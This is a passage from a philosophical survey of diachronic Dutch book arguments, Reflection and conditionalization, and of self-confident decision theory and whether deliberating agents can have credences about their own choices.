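In another version of the case, there is no surveyor. The woman knows she is a worrier, and her credence is 0.5 that tomorrow her credence in a leak will be 0.6. Conditional on that, her current credence in a leak is only 0.4, because she thinks the worry would be excessive. Distorted Reflection allows this, with an expected error of 0.2, but Reflection does not. The bookie offers the same bets, with "her credence tomorrow is 0.6" in place of "there are stains". The arithmetic is the same, so she again loses $0.10 whatever happens, though this time she seems only to have been realistic about herself.

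### Beliefs held at different times

Christensen answers that a loss on bets made at different times doesn't reveal a fault. Someone who believes A and not-A at once is inconsistent, but someone who believes A on Monday and not-A on Tuesday may just have changed her mind. Her two beliefs conflict the way two people's beliefs do when they disagree. A bookie could make a sure profit from two neighbours who disagree about the roof, even if neither is irrational. On this view both diachronic arguments fail, and conditionalization needs another defence.

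Briggs replies that people's earlier and later selves should fit together better than two strangers do, because otherwise people could not reason or plan. They may change their beliefs, but they should not adopt a policy of changing them in ways that make no sense to them now.

The reply is stronger if conditionalization is a rule about policies. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, points out that careful statements of the rule apply to an agent's present plans or dispositions for changing her credences, and only indirectly to the changes themselves. The woman has both the plan to go to 0.6 and the conditional credence of 0.4 today, so their conflict is unlike a change of mind. This seems to me a sufficient answer to Christensen, but it does not explain why the same bets should not also establish Reflection.

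### Briggs's suppositional test

Briggs thinks the loss in the second case reveals only self-doubt. A man who believes that a shop is open and also that it is shut is incoherent, because his beliefs can't both be true. A man who believes *that he holds* both of those beliefs is only self-doubting. He could be right about that, and may even have good evidence for it, but he must be wrong either about what he believes or about the shop.

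Briggs compares self-doubt to Moore's paradox. Someone who believes that it is raining, and also believes that she doesn't believe it, must be wrong about something. Yet it could be raining without her believing it. This differs from incoherence because she can coherently suppose that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it, but not that it is both raining and not raining.

The suppositional test applies the same idea to bets. It holds fixed the bets the agent actually makes and checks what they would pay at every possible world, including worlds where she has other credences and would have made other bets. If the bets lose at every world, she is incoherent. If they lose only at worlds where her credences would lead her to make them, they are still a Dutch book, but they reveal only self-doubt.

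Briggs illustrates this with bets made all at once. Suppose a red horse and a grey horse are in a race that at most one of them can win. An incoherent bettor gives each horse a credence of 0.3 but gives "one or the other" a credence of 0.8. She buys a ticket on "one or the other" for $0.80 and sells a ticket on each horse for $0.30. The payouts cancel whichever horse wins, so she loses $0.20 in every possible world.

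A second bettor has coherent credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, but she has credence 0.1 that her credence in "one or the other" is 0.2 too high. Call this proposition I. She thinks that I has no bearing on the race. She accepts a bet that wins her $0.18 if I is true and loses her $0.02 if it is false. She also agrees to make the three racing bets, at prices set by her credences, on condition that I is true. Since I is false, the racing bets are off and she loses $0.02. If proposition I had been true, she would have paid $0.80 for the "one or the other" ticket, lost $0.20 on the race and won $0.18 on I, so she would still have lost $0.02.

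If we hold fixed the bets she actually makes, with that ticket priced at $0.60, she gains $0.18 at a world where I is true, because the racing bets cost her nothing on balance and their payouts cancel. Her bets don't lose at every world, so she is only self-doubting.

The table gives the house-buyer's results in the same way. The "condition" in the first version is that there are stains, and in the second it is that her credence tomorrow is 0.6.

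| | First two bets only | All three bets |
|---|---|---|
| Condition true, roof leaks | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Condition true, roof sound | +$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Condition false, roof leaks | −$0.10 | +$0.30 |
| Condition false, roof sound | −$0.10 | −$0.70 |

She makes all three bets if the condition is true and two if it is false, so she loses $0.10 either way. The test also takes account of the other four results.

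In the Reflection case, suppose she stays calm and so makes only the first two bets. Those two bets would gain $0.50 at a world where she is worried and the roof is sound, so she is only self-doubting. Briggs follows Patrick Maher in holding that if she does become worried, the change itself violates conditionalization. Violating Reflection means suspecting that one will make such a change, whether or not one does.

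In the conditionalization case, suppose the surveyor finds no stains. She again makes only the first two bets, which would again gain her $0.50 at a world with stains and a sound roof. To avoid the same verdict, Briggs adopts Lewis's assumption that the agent can't be mistaken about her evidence, and counts only worlds where that evidence is true. This excludes every world with stains. She loses $0.10 at every remaining world, so she is incoherent.

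Briggs doesn't regard self-doubt as a fault. Someone who expects to be force-fed the drug LSQ ought to doubt her later beliefs. Another person may even choose to become incoherent because she thinks the drug is worth its effect on her judgment, and she should then expect to be incoherent.

### Self-doubt with self-knowledge

The two verdicts differ only because Briggs restricts the possible worlds in one case and not in the other. Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that the test therefore demands too much for coherence. An earlier version of the paper, *Diachronic Dutch Books*, uses a variant of the spaghetti case in which the diner only suspects that she will forget her dinner. (If she were certain of it, Briggs would have to call her incoherent.) She violates Reflection, and so far Briggs would count her as self-doubting.

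Suppose also that someone will offer her a bet tomorrow on what she ate, and that her response will show her what her credence is. The fact that she has that credence then becomes part of her evidence. Under Briggs's own restriction, the only worlds that still count are those where she has that credence, and she loses in all of them. The test therefore classes her as incoherent, although she has only learned something true about herself.

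Briggs accepted this result in correspondence with Mahtani, but argued that a coherent agent must be certain that she will conditionalize, and that doing so by luck is not enough. Mahtani answers with the example of someone watching a game of chess. A very reliable chess master tells her that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. She knows the rules, so she could work out which player it is. She runs through the moves quickly and gets the right answer, but she is confident, not certain. It would be harsh to call her incoherent because she might have made a mistake.

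I think Mahtani has the better argument. Briggs wanted to distinguish failing to conditionalize from suspecting that one will fail, but the reply treats the suspicion as a failure. Mahtani concludes that the two diachronic arguments must either both succeed or both fail, and that they probably fail.

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, later proposed another test. An agent is incoherent if her bets would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved, much as a set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation makes them all true. By this standard, the Dutch books for the rules of probability show incoherence and the one for Reflection does not, while conditionalization remains an open question. Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, objects that this test does not support some highly plausible requirements of coherence. Rescorla, in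 *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, makes the more basic objection that people bet on what a sentence means, so a bet on "her credence is 0.6" would be a different bet if the sentence meant that her credence was 1.2.

### What the bookie has to know

Rescorla agrees with Mahtani about Briggs's test but still finds a difference between the two books. The bookie in the Reflection case has to know tomorrow whether the woman's credence is 0.6. If it is 0.6 but he thinks it isn't, he won't sell her the third ticket, and she will gain $0.50 if the roof is sound.

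A defender of the argument could say that the agent surely knows her own credence, and that the bookie may know whatever she knows. Rescorla denies the first claim. A defence lawyer who is privately almost sure of his client's guilt may convince himself that he doubts it, and hardly anyone could tell a credence of 0.6 from one very slightly lower.

Lewis's argument for conditionalization has a similar weakness, because it assumes whatever the agent learns is true. If the surveyor mistakes a shadow for a stain and she believes him, she makes all three bets and gains $0.30 if the roof leaks. But Rescorla repairs this argument in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022). The bookie offers the third ticket whatever she learns, on the same terms as the first, so the sale is off if there are no stains. If she is certain of stains, $0.60 seems fair to her. If she is certain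 there are none, she expects the sale to be off and has no reason to refuse. She now loses $0.10 whether or not there are stains, and whatever she believes about them.

Rescorla also shows that no bookie can do this to an agent who conditionalizes and whose credences obey the rules of probability, even if she violates Reflection. Suppose the woman becomes certain that her credence in a leak is now 0.6, and conditionalizing on that changes her credence to 0.4. She is mistaken about her own credence, and she refuses to pay $0.60 for the third ticket. She has made only the first two bets, and will lose $0.10 on them because her credence is not 0.6. Rescorla doesn't call this a sure loss, because the woman believes that her credence is 0.6, in which case she will gain $0.50 if the roof is sound.

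On Rescorla's view, a loss is sure only if it occurs in every outcome that is possible from the agent's point of view. Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, so anyone who bets that they are different is bound to lose, but a person who doesn't know this is not incoherent. The same standard works better for Mahtani's diner. She will in fact know her credence tomorrow, but today she can't rule out being mistaken about it, so from her point of view she might still gain. The Reflection book may well succeed against an agent for whom such mistakes are impossible, but this doesn't trouble Rescorla, since no human being is such an agent.

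Zollman and Dorst show that the bookie may not need much insight into the agent's mind. Their agent from the previous section will learn that the coin landed heads if it did, but her credence in heads will stay at 0.5 if it landed tails. Each day she must post a price at which she will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if the coin landed heads. Today the bookie buys one for $0.50. If her price tomorrow is $1, he makes no further trades and collects $1 on his ticket. If it is still $0.50, the coin must have landed tails, so he sells her two worthless tickets for $1 in total. He makes $0.50 either way. She could stop him by inferring tails from her own price, but then she would no longer violate Reflection.

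Rescorla's defence therefore works best for agents whose bets are an unreliable guide to their credences. Zollman and Dorst suggest that bets could be unreliable in this way if random noise affects people's choices. But noise is a problem for every Dutch book, because even someone with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails would sometimes refuse one of the bets, so her loss would no longer be certain. One could ignore the noise and consider only the underlying credences, but then one has to decide how much the agent and the bookie may learn from what she does.

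Zollman and Dorst's other agent has no such escape, because she always knows her own credences. She too will learn that the coin landed heads if it did, but her credence in heads will stay at 0.5 if it landed tails. So when she finds that her credence is still 0.5, she should infer tails. Instead she gives credence 0.5 to the coin having landed heads without her learning it, a possibility she had ruled out the day before. She has abandoned a certainty without reason, which is a failure to conditionalize. A bookie can exploit her in every version of the argument that Zollman and Dorst consider.

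### Plans and fears

Pettigrew proves more generally that today's credences should be a weighted average of the credences one might have later, with the same weights for every proposition. A bookie can exploit anyone who violates this rule, and can offer her the same later bets whatever she learns. Suppose the house-buyer has credence 0.4 in a leak today but is bound to have at least 0.6 tomorrow. She will sell a ticket that pays $1 if there is a leak for $0.45 today and buy one back for $0.55 tomorrow. She loses $0.10 whether or not there is a leak, and the bookie needn't know what the surveyor found.

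Conditionalization follows from the general rule. Suppose that the agent will become certain of exactly one of several propositions, no two of which can be true together. If she becomes certain of E, her later credence in E will be 1, and otherwise it will be 0. For today's credence in E to be the weighted average of these, the weight on the first case must be Cr(E). Only that case contributes to her credence in A & E, so

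Cr(A & E) = Cr(E) × (her credence in A after becoming certain of E)

Dividing both sides by Cr(E) gives conditionalization, and nothing in the derivation requires E to be true.

The same derivation yields Reflection if E is "my credence in A is 0.6" and the agent will be certain of E exactly when it is true. For agents who will know their own credences, this seems to support Mahtani's claim that the two arguments either both succeed or both fail. But it matters which later credences one includes. Someone who is certain that she will take LSQ has only one possible later credence in being able to fly, 0.99, so the rule would require her to have that credence today. If she doesn't, a bookie can buy a ticket on her flying from her for $0.05 today and sell it back to her tomorrow for $0.95. She loses $0.90 in every possible world and can foresee this. Her doubt about flying is still reasonable,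 and she would do better to prevent tomorrow's purchase than to change her credence today.

When Pettigrew derives conditionalization, the later credences are the ones the agent's updating plan would produce. I think this draws Briggs's distinction better than the suppositional test does. Suppose that one house-buyer *plans* to respond to stains with a credence of 0.6, though by her own standards they warrant only 0.4. She is incoherent today, even if the surveyor finds nothing. Another plans to respond with 0.4 but fears that she will panic. Her plan is sound, and she only doubts that she will carry it out. A bookie who knows how they will react can take ten cents from either, so the loss alone doesn't show whether an agent is incoherent or only doubts herself.

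The distinction, drawn this way, still holds in Mahtani's examples. The diner doesn't plan to forget her dinner, and it makes no difference whether she will know her own credence tomorrow. The woman at the chess game plans to believe whatever follows from the rules, and she may or may not succeed. The distinction is less clear for people with settled faults. Pettigrew counts a disposition to update in a certain way as a plan, even if nobody consciously formed it. A lifelong worrier who always overreacts to bad news has such a disposition, whatever she intends, and it is hard to say whether she is incoherent or has only predicted her own behavior accurately.

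## Choosing without knowing one's own beliefs and preferences

A lifelong worrier may misjudge how worried she is today as well as how worried she will be tomorrow. The formulas for expected utility take as given an agent's credences, utilities and available acts, which together make up her decision situation. She has to be in some decision situation to choose, but she may not know which one.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if a person can know that she is in it whenever she is in it. He argues that only trivial conditions are luminous. Suppose a woman feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one moment to the next. At the last moment when she feels cold, she is almost exactly as confident of feeling cold as she will be a moment later, when she will no longer feel cold. A belief that comes so close to being false isn't knowledge,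 so at that last moment she feels cold but can't know it.

Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (2024), apply this to all three parts of a decision situation, which are the agent's credences, preferences and options. Nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. A dieter may believe he wants to lose weight more than he wants a snack, and be surprised to find himself eating another cookie. A man sees $100 on the sidewalk and thinks he can pick it up, but his back gives out as he bends, and he spends three days in hospital.

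People can also be badly wrong about their own beliefs. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, cites experiments on implicit bias in which people favour some résumés over others that are identical except for the racial associations of the name. Many would sincerely deny thinking that minorities are less qualified. If a belief is partly a disposition to act, as Roush holds, these people are mistaken about what they believe.

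### A bet that the agent cannot win

Isaacs and Levinstein compare two bets. In the first, Jane has credence 1/2 that it will rain, and someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if it stays dry and loses $1 if it rains. She expects to gain $0.50, so she accepts. It rains and she loses, but she was only unlucky, because with the same credences, utilities and options she would have won on a dry day.

In the second case, Jane again has credence 1/2 in rain, but her credence that she has this credence is only 1/2. The new bet wins her $2 if her credence in rain is *not* 1/2 and loses her $1 if it is. Her expected gain is again $0.50, so an agent who maximizes expected utility accepts. But this time she couldn't have won, because her credence in rain is 1/2 in any world where she faces this choice with her actual credences.

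Isaacs and Levinstein think a rational agent would refuse. They propose Anti-Futility: in a choice between A and B, a rational agent will not choose A if, holding fixed the facts of her decision situation, A must lead to a worse outcome than B. This is more demanding than the familiar rule against dominated options, which forbids an act only if it does worse in every possible state. Accepting the second bet would do better in states where Jane's credence in rain is 0.7, so the familiar rule permits it. Anti-Futility excludes those states because they don't match her actual decision situation. Jane can't both obey Anti-Futility and maximize expected utility as it is usually defined.

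No direct reply to this argument seems to have been published, but Roush had already objected to a similar one. Suppose a coin has landed heads under a cup, and someone bets on tails. She loses in every world where the coin landed heads, but this shows only that she doesn't know how it landed. Jane's credence in rain is also a contingent fact that she doesn't know. Roush accepts that one should hold fixed the credences that set an agent's odds. But when Jane bets on what her credence in rain is, her odds come from her credence *about* that credence, so only this second credence should be held fixed.

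This is a good defence of Jane's beliefs. Isaacs and Levinstein can grant it and still distinguish her credence from the coin. A decision rule takes her credences as inputs and produces an act, so her credence in rain is available to the rule even if she can't identify it, while the position of the coin is not.

### A loss in every world

The next example does not depend on ignoring any worlds. Jane's credence in rain is now either 0.6 or 0.4. She can't tell which, gives each a credence of 0.5, and regards which one she has as irrelevant to the weather. Someone offers her two tickets at 25 cents each. The first pays $1 if it rains and her credence in rain is 0.4. The second pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence in rain is 0.6.

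If her credence is 0.6, the first ticket is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × $1 = 30 cents to her and the second is worth 20 cents, so she buys only the first. If her credence is 0.4, the values are reversed and she buys only the second. Either way, the ticket she buys pays only if she has the other credence.

| | Rain, credence 0.6 | Rain, credence 0.4 | Dry, credence 0.6 | Dry, credence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
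| First ticket | −25¢ | declined | −25¢ | declined |
| Second ticket | declined | −25¢ | declined | −25¢ |
| Total | −25¢ | −25¢ | −25¢ | −25¢ |

In an ordinary Dutch book, the bets the agent makes would lose money in every world for anyone who held them, but someone who bought both of these tickets would pay 50 cents and collect $1 in two of the four worlds. Jane loses because her credence determines which ticket she buys. Isaacs and Levinstein call this a fixed-option Dutch book because the same bets are offered at the same prices in every world and only her choices vary. The seller needn't know anything about her credences.

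Under Briggs's suppositional test, Jane would be only self-doubting, because the ticket she actually buys would make a profit in a world where her credence was different. But the example is a problem for Roush, who proposes that an agent should normally treat the mere fact that she has a certain credence in rain as irrelevant to whether it will rain. Roush argues that this policy protects people who don't know their own credences from sure loss. Jane follows the policy exactly and still loses 25 cents whatever happens, though it may protect her from ordinary Dutch books.

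An agent who maximizes expected utility can avoid such losses if she trusts herself, meaning that, supposing her credence in rain is at least 0.6, she thinks rain is at least 60% likely. Jane doesn't trust herself in this way. If her credence is 0.4, she thinks, "Even if my credence in rain is 0.6, rain is only 40% likely." Isaacs and Levinstein don't consider this irrational, because a person's own opinions may be as opaque to her as a stranger's, and she may have reason to be suspicious of them. They would change the decision rule instead.

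### Self-confident decision theories

Let D be the proposition that the agent's decision situation is what it actually is. A self-confident decision theory computes expected utility from her credences conditional on D. The self-confident versions of evidential and causal decision theory, in the notation used earlier, are

Self-confident EDT: EU(A) = Σ Cr(Sᵢ | A & D) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Self-confident CDT: EU(A) = Σ Cr(Kᵢ | D) × U(A & Kᵢ)

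When D doesn't change the probabilities, these theories agree with the standard ones. Jane would still accept the first bet on rain. In the second bet, D entails that her credence in rain is 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of −$1 and she refuses it.

The new rule reverses her choices about the two tickets. If her credence in rain is 0.6, the first ticket can't pay. The second pays if it stays dry, which has a probability of 0.4 given D, so it is worth 40 cents and she buys it for 25. If her credence is 0.4, she buys the first ticket, which is also worth 40 cents. She now gains 75 cents in two of the four worlds and loses 25 cents in the other two.

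The agent doesn't have to discover D to follow the rule. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine an engineer building a robot servant named Hal, who will always be uncertain of his own credences. The engineer can't give Hal self-knowledge, but she can choose the function that takes his credences, utilities and available acts and returns an act. If she chooses a self-confident function, Hal will act as though he knew his decision situation, even if he remains as uncertain about it as before.

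### The argument from Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before she chooses. Let the propositions E be the possible answers to some question, exactly one of which is true. Then

Σ Cr(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max EU(A)

On the left side of the inequality, the agent picks the best act for each answer, and the formula averages the results. On the right, she has to pick one act for all the answers. As Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the inequality holds because the maximum of an average can't exceed the average of the maxima.

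Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the formula does not require the agent to learn the answer. It compares two sets of credences she might use to choose, and favours the ones conditional on the true answer. The question can be "What is my decision situation?" Suppose Jane's credence in rain is 0.6. By her own credences, her best fixed choice is to buy the first ticket, with an expected profit of 5 cents. If her choice could depend on which credence she has, she would buy the second ticket when it is 0.6, for an expected profit of 15 cents, and the first when it is 0.4, for 35 cents, which averages 25 cents.

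Isaacs and Levinstein mention a complication in a footnote. The theorem compares one credence function with its own conditional versions, but the self-confident rule would use a different function if Jane were in a different decision situation, and she need not expect that function to serve her well.

This matters in a variant of the example that is not theirs. Jane is in either a high state or a low state, and gives each a credence of 0.5. In the high state, her credence in rain is 0.6, whichever state she supposes she is in. In the low state, it is 0.5, the average of 0.9 if she supposes she is in the high state and 0.1 if she supposes she is in the low one. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 45 cents. Under the standard rule, she buys it in both states. Under the self-confident rule, she buys it only in the high state, because in the low state the ticket is worth only 10 cents to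 her on the supposition that she is in that state. By her high-state credences, the ticket is worth 60 cents in either state, so the standard rule has an expected profit of 15 cents and the self-confident rule only 7.5. If she is in the high state but doesn't know it, she should prefer the standard rule as a general policy.

Good's theorem also assumes that acts and states are independent. An agent that follows EDT in Newcomb's problem will pay not to see what is in the opaque box, so the theorem fails there. Schwarz gives an example in which it fails for CDT. A reliable predictor has predicted whether an agent will look out of the window. If the prediction was that she would look, the predictor put $1 in a black box. If it was that she wouldn't, the predictor put $2 in a white box. The other box is empty. The agent is 50% confident of each prediction. If she doesn't look, she will take the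 white box, for an expected $1. If she looks, she will conclude that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, for an expected $0.50. She should therefore not look, even though looking costs nothing.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a reader would enjoy a crime novel less if she first learned who the villain was. This doesn't count against self-confidence, because a self-confident agent learns nothing, so no surprise is spoiled. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow would replace the advice to look before one leaps with the advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. A self-confident rule does this without the agent having to look.

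Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the theorem can't show that every follower of EDT or CDT would prefer the self-confident version. They argue instead that an agent must expect conditioning on a truth to make her credences no less accurate, and that more accurate credences can't be worse for making decisions. If EDT or CDT implies otherwise, they take that as evidence against the theory. A defender of EDT is unlikely to agree, since EDT already favours ignorance in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein argue separately in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2023) that EDT is wrong to recommend "managing the news", though they don't think Newcomb's problem shows this.

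### Following a rule one cannot see

The philosopher Frank Jackson holds that a guide to action must in some sense be present to the agent's mind, but a self-confident rule often isn't. A self-confident agent will accept a bet that wins her a nickel if she is in the decision situation she is actually in, and kills her otherwise. She can't lose this bet, but she may well expect to die, and she won't understand why she accepted.

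Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the standard theories have the same defect. Suppose a woman has a high credence in rain but is very unsure what her credence is, and someone offers her a bet on rain at even odds. Under the standard theory she should accept because her credence is high, but she doesn't know that it is high. Isaacs and Levinstein think that if agents must act on facts about themselves that they can't know, they might as well do so in a way that wins their bets.

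Isaacs and Levinstein add that self-confident theories are sometimes easier to follow. Suppose Susan is deciding whether to smoke a Camel. She would rather smoke than not, and she believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer but that an underlying condition causes both smoking and cancer. She is unsure whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros, and unsure which of these preferences she associates with the condition. Standard EDT requires her to know whether smoking the Camel would be bad news by her own credences, and she can't tell. With self-confident EDT, she can reason by cases. Whatever her preferences are, D already includes them, so smoking the Camel would tell her nothing more about them or about the condition, and she should smoke. Isaacs and Levinstein give a similar argument for self-confident CDT in the Psychopath Button, a case where choosing an act is evidence that it will turn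 out badly.

This answers anyone who requires agents to calculate their expected utilities consciously, but it is less convincing as an answer to Jackson. Even if the woman who bets on rain doesn't know her credence, rain seems likely to her and the bet will probably seem reasonable, whereas the woman who bets her life for a nickel thinks she is doing something insane.

It is also unclear whether she can doubt what she bets on. Many decision theorists define credences by the choices an agent is disposed to make, so that anyone who will bet on a proposition at any odds counts as certain of it. Roush's view of belief has much the same consequence. A self-confident agent would therefore be certain of her decision situation and have no ignorance for the rule to overcome. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that inferring credences from choices in this way assumes that agents maximize expected utility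 in the standard way. They show how to represent a self-confident follower of EDT with two rankings, one of what she prefers and one of what she finds more likely, and her doubts about herself appear only in the second. Someone who thinks that preferences are the only evidence of belief will not accept the second ranking, but there are other reasons to include one, since preferences alone don't determine a unique set of credences in the usual framework for EDT.

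### Why not condition on height?

If an agent may act on truths about her credences that she doesn't know, why shouldn't she also act on her exact height, or on the whole truth about the world? Isaacs and Levinstein answer that standard decision theory already uses credences, utilities and available acts, but not heights. They don't object to using height in principle. If an engineer could build a robot whose choices responded directly to its height, it might be a good idea to have the robot act as though it knew its height. A robot that responded to every fact would be harder to build.

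On this account, the best rule for an agent depends partly on which facts can influence its choices. Schwarz discusses a similar question about belief. Suppose a clock's hand points at 3, but an observer can tell only that it points at 2, 3 or 4. She would have different evidence if it pointed anywhere else, so her having exactly this evidence entails that it points at 3. If her mind were perfectly sensitive to her evidence, she could conditionalize on having that evidence and become certain of the hand's position. But a person who can't tell 3 from 4 by looking presumably can't do this, since her mind would have to respond to a difference it doesn't register.

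Hal can be engineered to be self-confident if his program can read his credences from memory, because it can then use them even when his beliefs about them are wrong. Jane may not be psychologically able to do the same. Her credence in rain already affects her bets on the weather, but to be self-confident she would also need it to control her bets about that credence.

### Uncertainty about what one can do

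Available acts are a harder case than credences. Suppose a man leaving a concert thinks that the trains have stopped and that he can go home only by bus or taxi. If they have stopped, everyone will want a taxi and the bus will be quicker. If they are running, a taxi will be quickest of all. The trains are in fact running. By his own credences he should take the bus, but given that he could take a train, he should take a taxi. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a case with this structure and hold that the self-confident choice is better.

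But whether the trains are running is a fact about the railway, and the man's choice can respond to it only through his beliefs. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, suggests that some process inside the agent should be able to carry out the rules of decision theory without direct access to the surroundings. Such a process can access the agent's beliefs and desires even if the agent is unsure of them. By this standard, self-confidence about credences and utilities seems acceptable, but self-confidence about trains looks more like self-confidence about height.

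Isaacs and Levinstein say that traditional decision theory has little hope of guiding people who are unsure what they can do. Suppose John wants to pick up $100 from the ground but isn't sure his back will hold. He can't hedge by reaching partway, since that wouldn't get him part of the money. Schwarz thinks the problem lies in how theorists describe options. If "pick up the $100" counts as an option, John evaluates it by supposing that he picks up the money. In that case his back holds, so the calculation leaves out the risk to his back. By the same reasoning, someone with a slight fear of being paralysed would have a reason to raise her arms, because anyone who raises her arms isn't paralysed.

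One remedy is to say that John chooses only to *try* to pick up the money. Schwarz objects that an agent may also be unsure what she can try or intend to do. Intentions are also often too coarse. A skilled marksman adjusting to the wind in effect chooses among thousands of slightly different settings of his joints, and he couldn't say which one he has chosen.

Schwarz instead gives each decision an agent can make its own label in the agent's probability function. The agent learns by experience what tends to follow each decision, though the label itself doesn't describe the decision or entail anything about the world. A robot might give a probability of 0.8 to moving left if it chooses option X, and 0.2 to staying where it is. If it learns that the floor may be slippery, it might change both figures to 0.5.

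Suppose John thinks that deciding to pick up the money has an 80% chance of getting him $100 and a 20% chance of causing an injury he would pay $1,000 to avoid. The expected value of that decision is 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $1,000 = −$120, so he should leave the money. He doesn't need to know whether he can pick it up, because the probabilities he gives the outcomes already include his uncertainty about his back.

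This works only if the agent can make the decision. Schwarz imagines a demon who watches a man's brain and will strike him down if it detects that he is *about* to decide to turn left. Even if the man only suspects that the demon exists, he seems to have a reason not to decide to turn left. But the demon would act before he finished deciding, so if we suppose that he decides to turn left, there is no demon, and the danger again drops out of the calculation. Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, but admits that excluding agents who merely suspect they lack full control is more worrying.

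## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own options

Schwarz's labels put an agent's possible decisions into her probability function alongside facts about the weather and the trains, so presumably she can have a credence in each decision. Some philosophers deny that she can have one while she is still choosing. Isaac Levi summarized this view by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction. A woman reading a wine list may have been 70% confident this morning that she would order red tonight, and the waiter may be 70% confident of it now. On Levi's view, she shouldn't have any such credence herself until she has decided.

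An act credence is the credence an agent has, while deliberating, that she will take a given option. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of Levi's view. The strong thesis is that a deliberating agent has no act credences. The weak thesis is that she has no act credence of 0 or 1, so she may think she is 70% likely to order red wine but can't be certain that she will. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends both, with the small correction that she may be certain she will order *some* wine on the list.

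Neither thesis applies to other people's choices, and most defenders also exempt the agent's own later choices. But the strong thesis affects beliefs about more than the act. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek imagines a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, whose wife is likely to worry if he goes to Iraq. Suppose his credence that she will worry is 0.9 if he goes to Iraq and 0.1 if he goes to Italy. If his overall credence that she will worry is 0.3, his credence that he will go to Iraq has to be (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. So if he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether his wife will worry.

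### What the two theses would remove

Game theorists often assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that all the players are rational, all of them know this, all of them know that they know it, and so on. A player who knows that she is rational, and can work out which moves are irrational, knows that she won't make those moves. The weak thesis rules out such knowledge. The strong thesis also rules out shared prior probabilities for every combination of moves, because each combination includes one of the player's own moves. Robert Aumann relied on such priors in 1987 to defend correlated equilibrium as a solution for games. Rabinowicz thinks game theory could usually work with players who believe only that the *other* players are rational, but he doesn't know whether results like Aumann's can be derived without shared priors.

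EDT seems to need credences in acts because Cr(S | A) is usually defined as a ratio with Cr(A) as its denominator. One could instead treat conditional credences as basic, so an agent can have a credence in S given A without having one in A. Levi accepts such theories but thinks Newcomb's problem, as philosophers usually use it, is not a proper decision problem.

To see why, suppose an agent knows only that 99% of people predicted to take one box do so, and that 99% of those predicted to take both boxes do so. To apply EDT, she needs the probability of each prediction given each choice. Calculating these requires a credence *p* that the predictor expected her to take one box. Given that she takes one box, the million is 99% likely to be there if *p* is 0.5, and only 50% likely if *p* is 0.01. But once she has a value for *p*, her credence that she will take one box has to be 0.99*p* + 0.01(1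 − *p*), which is an act credence. She can avoid having one only if she knows from the start how likely each prediction is given each choice.

### Betting on one's own choice

Someone with credence 0.3 in rain should pay up to $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and up to $3 for one that pays $10. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that this doesn't hold for bets on one's own acts.

Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee, and having tea rather than coffee is worth $0.50 to her. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she drinks coffee. If it costs $0.45, she can buy it, drink coffee and make $0.55, which more than compensates her for missing the tea. If it costs $0.55, she would make only $0.45, so she refuses it and drinks tea. The most she will pay is $0.50, however likely she thought she was to drink coffee. For other prizes, the most she will pay is the prize minus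 $0.50.

| Prize if she drinks coffee | Most she will pay | Price divided by prize |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | $0.10 | 0.17 |
| $1.00 | $0.50 | 0.50 |
| $10.00 | $9.50 | 0.95 |

If the last column showed her credence in drinking coffee, she would have three different credences at once. The prices measure only how much she prefers tea. Liu and Price explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) that a bet on one's own act adds a reward for performing it. Spohn concluded that she has no credence about which drink she will choose.

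Levi's version of the argument uses a ticket on the agent's preferred option, tea. She would pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if she drinks tea, since she can buy it, drink tea and lose nothing. If her credence that she will drink tea equals the highest price she would pay divided by the prize, she is certain that she will drink it. By the weak thesis, coffee is then no longer an option for her. The same reasoning eliminates every inferior option in every choice, so the advice to choose the best option never rules out anything she could do. Levi thinks principles of choice must sometimes rule out something the agent could do, and therefore rejects act credences.

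Rabinowicz objects that being willing to buy the ticket *and* drink tea is different from being willing to buy the ticket. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Similarly, a woman who has any doubt that she will drink tea shouldn't pay a dollar for a ticket that can at best return her dollar. Levi answers that she is choosing the drink and the ticket together, so this doubt can't arise. If she evaluates the ticket by itself, she is treating the drink as something outside her control and is no longer deliberating about it.

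Levi seems right about this, but his point doesn't establish the strong thesis. Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no proper betting rates for her options, and concludes that credences and betting rates are sometimes different things. The offer of a bet can change the credence it is supposed to measure. Hájek, for example, is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident after betting a million dollars on it, because the bet would keep him awake.

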